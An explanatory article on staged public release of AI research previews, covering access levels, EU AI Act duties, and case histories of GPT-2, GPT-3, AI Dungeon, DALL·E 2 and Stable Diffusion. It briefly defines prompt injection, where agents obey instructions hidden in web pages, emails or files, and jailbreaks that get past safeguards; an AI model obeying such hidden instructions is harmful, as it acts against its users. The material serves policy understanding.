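# Staged public release of AI research previews

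## What a research preview is and how a release is staged

A research preview is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that its developer has opened to outside users while still calling it unfinished. Companies also use the words "beta" and "experiment", and none of these labels has a fixed technical meaning. A company that has just trained a language model can keep it for its own staff, who might write code with it or use it to help build the next model. It can also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model while the model stays on the company's servers. Or it can offer the model to anyone through a free chat window. These options expose very different numbers of people to the same model's faults.

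Developers often take a system through several such arrangements in planned steps, with time to learn between them. This is called staged release, and a research preview is usually one of the steps. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses the term "iterative deployment" for the broader practice of releasing successive systems to the public and correcting each one based on experience in use. Staging normally ends in general availability, when any customer can use the system without application or vetting.

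### From internal use to downloadable weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from most closed to most open, drawing on systems publicised from 2018 to 2022. It places each example at the level at which its developer first released it.

| Level | What people outside the developer can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly; they may not know that the system exists | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
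| Gradual or staged | Use each version as the developer releases it | GPT-2, Stable Diffusion |
| Hosted | Type requests into a website or app | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | Connect their own software to the model, and sometimes adjust it with their own data | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and modify a copy, without components such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Obtain every component | GPT-J, BLOOM |

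The main divide in this scale is whether the developer releases the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer. At the hosted and API levels, the developer keeps the weights and users see only the model's outputs.

A developer can still use a fully closed system for real work, such as research on its next model. This use of an unreleased model is called internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public release, and that a company may never release some of the models it uses internally.

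Staged release fits the scale awkwardly because it has its own level, even though it is a way of moving between levels. Solaiman acknowledges that GPT-2 would now count as downloadable. Gating, or choosing who gets access, is also a separate decision that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access.

Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) gives a theory for the middle of the scale, where the developer keeps the system and users interact with it at arm's length. The aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading widely while leaving safe ones available. The developer therefore has to restrict what users can do and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the system. Shevlane's shorter account, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, presents structured access as a way out of the dilemma that laboratories face when they decide how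 to share large models with a broad range of abilities. An API suits the purpose well because, as Solaiman points out, it lets the developer track what each user does and cap the number of requests, and users are unlikely to produce a modified version of a model they never hold.

The same weights can also be used in quite different products. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, distinguish a model from the system that a developer builds around it. A chatbot, for example, may add a user interface, standing instructions to the model, an external content filter and logs of user activity. The paper treats safety measures as part of the whole system, because a model alone lacks the context to judge misuse accurately. A developer can therefore change the risk of a release considerably without retraining the model.

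### What a developer can stage

Between stages, a developer can change the model's size, who has access, which capabilities are enabled and how strict the safeguards are.

Model size is the crudest of these ways to stage a release. In 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first. Smaller models tend to be worse at most tasks, including the useful ones, so holding back the large version withholds benefits as well as dangers. Size also unintentionally limits who can use a downloaded model, since ordinary consumer hardware cannot run the largest ones.

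Developers have finer control over a release when they grant access by person or group. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) describes a gradual release that begins with a few selected deployers (organisations that use the model or build it into a service) and then moves to a wider user base. In between, a developer may admit applicants from a waiting list, or only paying subscribers. Vetted access is stricter, because the developer or a government first checks each user's identity and purpose. People can still get around these restrictions. Solaiman mentions users who share their screens or login details, and researchers who pass the model files to colleagues, but she still considers gating a useful barrier.

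Capabilities can arrive separately too. A chat model may launch without the ability to search the web or run code, and gain both later. OpenAI first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 through a hosted interface and added an API seven months afterwards. Staging capabilities matters more for AI agents, which take actions such as clicking through web pages on a user's behalf. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which they wrongly obey instructions hidden in a web page, email or file, and this does more damage if the agent can send money than if it can only summarise. Gipiškis and colleagues also list a contractual version of this control, in which the provider limits deployers to a predefined set of uses.

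Safeguards are the refusal training, automatic filters, monitoring and account rules a developer uses to try to prevent harmful use or behaviour. Users constantly look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. How strict the safeguards should be depends partly on taste and values. Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, came with a filter that mainly blocked sexual images and did little about violence and gore. Solaiman treats this as a value judgement about which kinds of content are unsafe. A developer may start with strict filters and relax them as evidence comes in, or keep them strict for the public and relax them for vetted users.

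These controls can substitute for one another. A company that wants a large audience on the first day can use strict filters and offer few capabilities, and one that wants to test a powerful agent can keep the group of users small.

### Between two stages

Developers use the time between stages to collect evidence. They read usage logs and complaints, look for accounts that break the rules, and commission red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or cause harm before others do. Outside researchers may contribute, as OpenAI's external partners did during the release of GPT-2. Large numbers of ordinary users also reveal behavior that a test plan doesn't cover. Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of a language model that turns out to be convincing on medical questions, although nobody developed it for that or verified its accuracy.

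No standard sets how long this should take. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on social effects needs weeks or months, and sometimes years, which is a long time in a competitive market.

The developer then has to decide whether to release the system. Some companies bind themselves in part with a safety policy that sets capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Pistillo quotes one that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set for a model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher" at the company. But a threshold covers one danger, and most release decisions involve many smaller ones. Gipiškis and colleagues say that judging whether a risk is acceptable is arguably the most difficult step in the process, because it mixes technical and moral questions. In the context of European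 law, they argue that neither the safety engineers nor their managers should settle the moral questions alone. In a voluntary preview, the company usually settles them itself, without outside input. Developers usually publish their test results in a system card (or model card), a report on the tests, risks and safeguards of a released system.

The developer can decide to widen access, keep it at the current level while it fixes problems, or withdraw the system. Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica, a language model, within three days, after people pointed out risks such as the generation of disinformation.

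### What a developer can take back

Taking down a demo or an API is technically easy because every request passes through machines the developer controls. The developer can close one account, change a filter for all users at once, swap the model for an older version or shut the service down.

None of this works once other people have the weights. Anyone who downloads a copy can run it on their own computer, remove the content filters and copy the files again. Gipiškis and colleagues conclude that nobody can decommission such a model, whether the developer released the weights or they got out through a security breach. Stability AI planned to offer a hosted version of Stable Diffusion before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began. A developer can still forbid certain uses in a licence, but it can't monitor what people do with their copies, and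 lawsuits are slow and expensive.

The order of steps therefore matters. Gipiškis and colleagues describe a sequence in which the developer first gives API access to trusted partners or the public, then does further safety training where needed, and finally releases the weights only if it is confident that they pose minimal systemic risk. A company can stop at any point before releasing the weights, but doing so limits outside research, since researchers can examine a downloadable model far more thoroughly than one behind an interface.

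Hosted access is also only partly reversible. Closing a service does not recall the text, code or images that users have already made with it, and some attacks require only the ability to send queries. If a competitor releases an equally capable model without restrictions, malicious users can switch to that one, as Gipiškis and colleagues observe.

### Why developers open systems early

The reasons developers give are mostly about learning. They want feedback from people who will try things their own staff did not think of, and they want to find harms while the system is still easy to correct. Some add that the public and its institutions need time to adapt to a technology before stronger versions arrive. Outsiders tend to point instead to revenue from subscriptions and API fees, a reputation that draws investors and recruits, and the wish to get ahead of a rival. A single release can serve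 all of these purposes. Companies' reasons for withholding details of how a model was trained are similarly mixed, and Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property alongside misuse.

### The label in European law

Calling a system a research preview warns users to expect faults, but the label has very little legal effect under the European Union's AI Act. The Act places duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or model and brings it to market under its own name. Those duties depend on what the provider does with the system or model.

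The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists the AI Act's 68 definitions as they stood before the European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026. None of them defines a preview or a beta. "Placing on the market" means making a system or general-purpose model available on the EU market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use there as part of a "commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays, so being free does not exempt a preview.

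The Act does not define "commercial activity". Pistillo interprets the phrase using the European Commission's general guide to EU product rules, where it covers providing goods in a business-related context. A company that offers a free chatbot to improve its product or win future customers seems to fall well within that. The Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models (those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks) supports this reading. It says a model can reach the market through an API, a download, a cloud service, integration into an application or any other means. The Commission's examples, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, include a chatbot on a web interface and an app in an app store.

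The Act's exemptions for research probably don't cover a public preview. Article 2 excludes systems and models developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development, but members of the public use a preview to write emails and debug programs, and the company usually intends to develop a product. Another exemption covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but a public preview probably ends that period. The definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception for research and prototyping, with the same time limit.

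The Act does not treat testing in real-world conditions as placing a system on the market if the testing is temporary, is meant to check that the system conforms to the Act, and meets the conditions of Article 57 or 60. The related definitions include a written testing plan and participants' informed consent, and clicking past a "research preview" notice falls well short of these.

So a provider that offers a free preview to people in the EU very probably has to meet the ordinary duties. For a general-purpose model, these include technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. If the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 floating-point operations of training computation, the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. According to its FAQ, the Commission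 enforces these duties with fines from 2 August 2026. The Commission sets out its reading of the Act in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). These are not binding, and the final interpretation rests with the Court of Justice of the European Union.

Where a preview is released and what text accompanies the label can still matter legally. A developer that keeps the preview out of the EU has not placed the model on the Union market. The Act determines a system's "intended purpose" partly from the provider's instructions and promotional statements, so a notice that rules out medical use, for example, may affect how the law classifies the system. The notice would have to match what the company says elsewhere, and the Act also has a category for reasonably foreseeable misuse.

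The law is much less settled for models that a company uses only internally. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble exempts a provider's own model from the duties for general-purpose models when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo argues that internal systems may still come under the Act, since "putting into service" includes supply for the provider's own use in the Union, but he regards the matter as open. A developer has a stronger case that the Act does not apply if it keeps a model in-house than if it releases the model as a free preview.

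## GPT-2 in 2019: releasing a model one size at a time

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model predicts the next word in a text, and OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of writing from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue for a page or more in a similar style, but it also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. On topics common in its training data, such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT.

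AI researchers usually shared their trained models at the time. OpenAI published a technical paper and the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, but held back the three larger versions, along with the training data and code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam and abusive posts. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model. By withholding it, OpenAI hoped to limit who could do so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

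### Four releases in nine months

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it released the second model. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes the staged approach as a revision of OpenAI's original stance, although OpenAI later wrote of its "original staged release plan". OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, as ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) reported that day.

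| Release in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a small model, while the full one might produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | The risk was substantially lower than for the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | People had found useful applications, and OpenAI had seen minimal evidence of misuse |
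| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Readers found its text only slightly more credible than the previous model's, there was no strong evidence of misuse, and OpenAI wanted to complete a test case for other developers |

OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and later restated them.

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe the work done between releases. Most of them worked at OpenAI, and several of the others belonged to its research partners. OpenAI gave four institutions access to the larger models: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Its standard agreement required partners to report every four weeks and to submit manuscripts for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher.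 OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. Much of the evidence behind the later releases therefore came from OpenAI or from researchers who needed its approval to publish.

### How credible readers found the text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2. In their early experiments, a person picked the most readable samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged such stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI said findings like this made it more cautious about releasing language models.

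The follow-up study removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program deleted advertisements and other stray text. Kreps and McCain then recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read one story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity, each from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and converted the total to a 1-to-10 scale.

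The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The smallest of the three scored significantly lower than the other two, but the difference between the top two was not statistically significant. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible, and none indicated that they thought a machine had written it. One reader objected that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

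OpenAI said in November that the small gap between the two largest models made it more inclined to release the full one. The study only partly supports this reasoning. Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more respondents, and all the stories concerned the same event. The full model's best stories also did better than its average suggests, with 19 readers giving it perfect marks, compared with 14 for the 774-million model. A propagandist who can discard bad drafts cares mostly about the best ones. The comparison favoured release partly because OpenAI had already published the 774-million model in August. The full model's advantage over the 355-million model was more than four times as large.

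### Whether software could detect it

In its first detection experiments, OpenAI trained a simple classifier to tell GPT-2's output from human writing by the frequency of words and word pairs. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The classifier reached 88% accuracy on the smallest model's text and 74% on the largest model's. When OpenAI restricted GPT-2 to the 40 most likely words at each step, which makes the text more predictable, accuracy rose to 97% and 93%.

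OpenAI built a stronger detector from Facebook's language model RoBERTa, and it identified text from the full GPT-2 model with about 95% accuracy. Its accuracy was lower on short passages and also varied with the sampling method used to generate the text and the samples used to train the detector.

OpenAI estimated that a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to work in practice, because people write so much online. At a 5% false positive rate, a detector would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million human posts. OpenAI therefore recommended combining detectors with human judgement and other signals, such as how many accounts share an internet address. It also published its detector's code, while acknowledging that this would help people evade the detector.

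### Training it on extremist writing

The Middlebury researchers, who study terrorism and extremism, asked whether an extremist group could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. They fine-tuned four versions of the model, training each one further on a small collection of texts from a different ideology. The white supremacist collection, for example, contained manifestos by mass shooters, and the jihadist one contained speeches by the leader of the Islamic State. They had each version complete the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is" about 50 times, and used keyword counts and topic analysis to check whether the completions fitted the source material.

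The versions quickly picked up the vocabulary and positions of their sources, but they made some mistakes. The white supremacist version, for example, attacked Christianity for several lines, probably because it had learned from a passage in which the manifesto's author set out views he meant to refute. The researchers had shown that making propaganda was feasible, but they had not yet tested whether it would persuade anyone.

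Fine-tuning also made the text much harder to detect. The Middlebury team tested it with Grover, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that writes and detects fake news. On a small sample, Grover missed most of the fine-tuned text but almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated. The researchers concluded that even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same network would be good reason for suspicion.

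In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings could change its plan to release the full model, but it did not specify in advance what kind of finding would stop the release. The Middlebury results showed that one of the feared uses was technically possible, and OpenAI still released the full model in November.

### The search for actual misuse

OpenAI also looked for misuse of the models it had already released by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, and by consulting security experts and officials. Solaiman and colleagues divide potential abusers into unskilled individuals, people who can program something like a spam bot, and well-resourced groups such as state agencies. On the forums, OpenAI found some discussion of misuse, which it attributed to the press coverage in February and which had declined by mid-May.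 The people discussing it showed little understanding of the technology. By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, documentation or actual cases of such misuse.

This is decent evidence against the fear that amateurs would turn the smaller models into working tools within weeks, since they would probably have shared code or boasted about it where OpenAI was looking. It is very weak evidence about more capable attackers, who don't need to plan in public. Solaiman and colleagues concede that criminal groups or states could have been working undetected, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. OpenAI also couldn't rely on recognising generated text in circulation, given the detection results.

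OpenAI's search was also limited because the full model was not public during the nine months of monitoring. OpenAI could not tell whether a lack of abuse meant that GPT-2 was not much use to abusers or that withholding the best version had worked.

### Outsiders rebuild the model

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that copying the model would cost about $50,000 for a month of rented computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected a successful replication to take at least a couple of months.

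Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model of the same size by June. He had intended to publish it but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) acknowledges that his model performed significantly worse than GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated its work, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters.

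Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 in August, shortly after OpenAI's third release. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied, and stresses that neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted Grover's code and collected their own training data by following OpenAI's description. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard datasets they tried.

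OpenAI had shown that a bigger model of a known type worked and had explained roughly how to build it, so others needed only money and time to replicate it. Solaiman and colleagues accept that withholding the model could not stop motivated people from doing so.

The students' dataset, OpenWebText, stayed in use longer than their model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that it was the most downloaded dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face from February into April 2023. Gokaslan attributes its popularity to the fact that OpenAI never released its own dataset. OpenWebText also contributed to RoBERTa, the model OpenAI built its detector on. Replication has since become far cheaper, at least for the smallest GPT-2, which Willison (2024) notes anyone could train from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

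### The dispute over publication

Many language researchers reacted badly to the February announcement. In Howard's summary, they complained that the model was mostly a larger version of an earlier one and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate hype. The press launch added to the suspicion. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, so a wave of stories about an AI too dangerous to release appeared on the same day. Howard thought the first complaint missed the point, since the public cares about what a system can do, not whether its algorithm is new. OpenAI's motive is harder to judge, because it clearly gained publicity but also spent months on studies and legal agreements that a publicity stunt would not have required.

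In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), published in the online magazine The Gradient, Hugh Zhang argued for open science. He argued that society has to restrict destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but that deceptive ones, such as Photoshop, lose most of their power once people know about them. He also warned that other laboratories might copy OpenAI's secrecy, making results harder to check and build on. If OpenAI felt it needed a delay, he wanted it to commit to a release date.

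In his reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), Eric Zelikman doubted that awareness would be enough. People can learn to distrust photographs, he argued, but they depend on written language for almost everything they tell each other, and a flood of convincing fake comments could make the public seem to agree when it did not. He expected a copy of the model to appear within months. He supported OpenAI mainly because he thought researchers should work out their rules on a model with limited consequences before they faced a more dangerous one. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, similarly told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

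Cohen objected on more practical grounds that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting their own output. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector outperformed detectors of similar size built from GPT-2. In May, OpenAI had also published about 250,000 samples from each of the four models under each sampling setting, so outsiders could study the full model's output without its weights. But they could not fine-tune the full model and test detectors on the result, and fine-tuning had defeated Grover.

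Howard didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model. He liked the extra time a delay would give, and compared it to computer security, where researchers who find a flaw are expected to warn those affected before publishing it. But he thought the most serious threat was a foreign government, which could easily afford the $100,000 that small organisations trying to defend themselves could not.

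### What the delay achieved

OpenAI gained about six months before a comparable model, OpenGPT-2, was public. Holding back the original for roughly two more months protected very little, because anyone who wanted a model of that size could download the students' version. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had not been particularly useful for something so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent.

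GPT-2's staged release had some influence. The Allen Institute and the University of Washington released Grover in steps, and Hugging Face held back some of its models. OpenAI learned that sharing a model with outside researchers took long negotiations with each institution. It could also rarely find out how close other groups were to replicating GPT-2, which was a serious problem because the value of waiting depended on what those groups would do.

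Another weakness of staging by size was that OpenAI could not recall weights once people had downloaded them. If it had discovered serious abuse in October, it could have held back only the full model. OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, and gave outsiders access through an API.

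## GPT-3 and DALL·E 2: access by application and waiting list

OpenAI released GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, on 11 June 2020 through an API, the company's first commercial product. Users had to apply for access. Like GPT-2, the model continued whatever text a user supplied. Users could include a few examples of a task in that text, so the same model could translate, classify reviews or draft articles.

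OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of the weights. Sales would help pay for its research. The models were also too large and expensive for most organisations other than big companies to run themselves. Finally, OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or ending a customer's access, which it could not do with downloaded weights.

The second reason explains why a small business might want an API, but not why OpenAI couldn't also offer the weights. The other two, revenue and safety, both required OpenAI to keep the weights to itself, since a company with its own copy would not have to pay OpenAI or follow its rules. It is hard to tell how much each of these two reasons influenced the decision.

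In a later comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, OpenAI said that GPT-3 was much more capable than any earlier language model, so the question of how to release it came up again. The company had found no strong evidence that people were misusing GPT-2, which might have been a reason to release GPT-3 openly too.

### The private beta

OpenAI started with a private beta because it expected surprising uses, good and bad. The beta was free for the first two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Early users included Reddit, the study-tool company Quizlet and the Middlebury Institute, whose researchers had trained GPT-2 on extremist writing. By September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for the API (OpenAI, 2020). That month it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in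 Microsoft's products.

A developer with access to the API could experiment, but needed a second approval before launching a product. In this "production review", OpenAI asked who the users would be, how risky the product was and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. It paid particular attention to how open-ended the product was, because one that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt was especially easy to abuse. Developers could reduce the risk by having a person check the output, limiting its length or subject, filtering it, or restricting who could use the product.

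OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages by model size, giving everyone each version at the same time. It now staged access by person and by use, so two GPT-3 customers could have the same model but very different permissions.

### AI Dungeon

One serious problem came to light in a customer's product, the online adventure game AI Dungeon. The player types an action, and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a start-up in Utah, launched the game in December 2019 on an older OpenAI model. In the summer of 2020, OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3 and promoted the game as an example of what the technology could do, as Simonite reported in *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

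This product was risky by the criteria of OpenAI's review, because players could type almost anything and the model would continue the story. Some players used it to write sexual fiction. Latitude tried a filter that replaced the word "rape" with "respect" but later dropped it, according to the copy of Simonite's article in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI.

A new monitoring system then showed OpenAI that some players were prompting the game to generate sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately, according to a case study by the technology blog Techdirt. On 26 April 2021, Latitude began testing a filter without telling its players, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. The filter also flagged innocent text, including one player's story that contained an "8-year-old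 laptop", according to Futurism. Futurism also reports that other players felt manual checks invaded their privacy.

In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude says that it agreed with the ban, but that OpenAI made it choose between building its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which would have blocked ordinary fantasy violence. Latitude believed that OpenAI might otherwise shut the game down, so it rushed out a poor filter. The accounts differ on whether OpenAI had already prohibited the material. Utah Business says it breached OpenAI's terms of service, while Latitude says OpenAI changed its policy to ban it.

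OpenAI could detect the problem because the game's text passed through its servers, and it could make Latitude respond because it controlled access to the model. It had claimed these advantages for an API. But OpenAI acted only in the spring after Latitude got GPT-3, and the hurried fix caused problems, many of them for players who had done nothing wrong. Reviewing a product's design before launch could also reveal only part of what its users would ask for.

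### The end of the waiting list and the lessons of two years

OpenAI ended the GPT-3 waiting list on 18 November 2021, 17 months after the launch. Developers in supported countries could sign up and start immediately, although OpenAI still reviewed their applications before they went live. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to progress on safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions more closely. It still banned adult content because its system could not reliably distinguish harmful from acceptable uses, and its rules prohibited political campaigning.

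OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) described what the company had learned from the API. Its early risk assessments had given the most attention to influence operations, in which a government or political group spreads misleading material to sway the public. Because people had written long misleading articles in earlier campaigns, OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's output. It then ran a pilot study of long-form generation and found that the caps had little effect on rule-breaking. It came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk.

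OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3, and their aims were much broader than disinformation. Some wanted to promote dubious medical products with spam, and others used the model to role-play racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not anticipated these uses or not expected them to be so common. It admitted it had been slower to deal with some misuse where it lacked a clear policy. This would fit Latitude's account, although OpenAI did not mention AI Dungeon.

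The evidence that disinformation was rarer than feared is fairly weak. OpenAI did not publish how many of the cases were influence operations, and said only that it was exploring ways to share such statistics. It also chose its customers for most of the period, which probably kept some abusers out. A careful propagandist would be harder to spot than someone mass-producing advertisements for fake cures. OpenAI's experience is convincing evidence that its list of expected abuses was incomplete, but much weaker evidence of how often the expected ones occurred.

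Existing benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, had not prepared OpenAI for this. Some measured a single narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped very different harms as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions even though customers were using GPT-3 to write, and the test prompts often didn't resemble those of real users. The benchmarks could also miss kinds of output that OpenAI had found correlated with misuse, such as erotic content.

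OpenAI responded by developing its own tests and classifiers. It used the classifiers to filter the training data for later models, and acknowledged that it had filtered GPT-3's data less aggressively than it might have because it had first seen the model as an internal research project. Some safety work also had commercial value. Developers using the API overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained, as part of its long-term safety research, to follow users' intentions.

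### DALL·E 2 from 200 users to open sign-up

OpenAI opened DALL·E 2, which generates images from written descriptions, much faster than it had opened GPT-3. DALL·E 2 went from a small research preview to open sign-up in less than six months.

| Date in 2022 | Who could use DALL·E 2 | Use reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April | 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users | |
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 more people each week from the waiting list | 3 million images in total |
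| 20 July | A further 1 million people, by invitation over several weeks | |
| 28 September | Anyone who signed up | More than 1.5 million users and 2 million images a day |
| 3 November | Developers as well, through an API | More than 3 million users and 4 million images a day |

An OpenAI timeline (2022) gives the size of the first group. The later usage figures come from OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) and *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022).

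The weekly admissions kept the preview small. Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution* reported that users numbered in the low thousands when its journalist joined, according to an OpenAI spokeswoman. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that the company's systems had flagged less than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images as possible violations of its content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those, or fewer than 15 in every 100,000 images. OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible.

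The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) converted these percentages into about 450 violations among 3 million images. But OpenAI's figure covered only images that users had downloaded or shared, and Jang did not say how many there were. The rate was also low partly because OpenAI had picked the first users, used text filters to block some requests before they produced an image, and asked users not to share realistic faces. It was therefore a poor guide to how a million strangers would use the system.

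The preview was more useful for finding particular faults. Users flagged biased images, and OpenAI used their reports to develop and evaluate a change to how the system handled prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that, in an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely after the change to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

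In July, OpenAI began charging. Beta users got 50 free credits in their first month and 15 in each later month, and could buy 115 more for $15. One credit paid for one prompt, which usually returned four images. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) also gave users the right to sell their images, including those from the preview. The preview had admitted up to 1,000 people a week and had probably reached about 10,000 by July, so the invitations increased the number of potential users roughly a hundredfold. Even so, Michigan Public (2022) noted that it was still unclear whether DALL·E would ever fully open to the public.

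OpenAI relaxed its rules on faces in two steps. In June, it allowed users to share realistic faces of people who did not exist, after adding measures to block images of public figures. It still rejected uploaded photographs with realistic faces, because someone could edit them into deceptive or sexual images. The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 now lets you upload and edit faces* notes that an earlier test version had allowed such uploads until OpenAI removed the feature for safety reasons.

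OpenAI lifted the upload ban on 19 September. In an email quoted by Gizmodo (2022), it said its filters had become better at rejecting sexual, violent and political content, and that it had built new ways to detect misuse. It also mentioned demand from users, including a reconstructive surgeon who had used DALL·E to help patients visualise results. Users still needed the consent of anyone whose picture they uploaded. The quoted passages don't include figures on how often the new filters failed, so outsiders had to trust OpenAI that the evidence supported the change.

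### Stable Diffusion and the pressure to open

Stability AI planned a more open release for its image generator, Stable Diffusion, which it built with the video-software company Runway, researchers at LMU Munich and others. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reported that more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day, close to the number that DALL·E's 1.5 million users were making daily in September. The cost of running GPT-3 was one of OpenAI's reasons for keeping it behind an API, but Stable Diffusion could run on a consumer graphics card, so cost would not keep many people from using it.

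In August 2022, Stability AI gave Stable Diffusion to just over a thousand researchers and promised a public release soon, as ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported. Before the public release, the weights leaked onto the discussion board 4chan, where users made pornographic images of celebrities. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the episode to 17 August. Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, called the leak "unfortunate", according to a TechCrunch article quoted in Mind Matters' *New Text-to-Art Image Generator Easier to Misuse, Critics Say* (2022).

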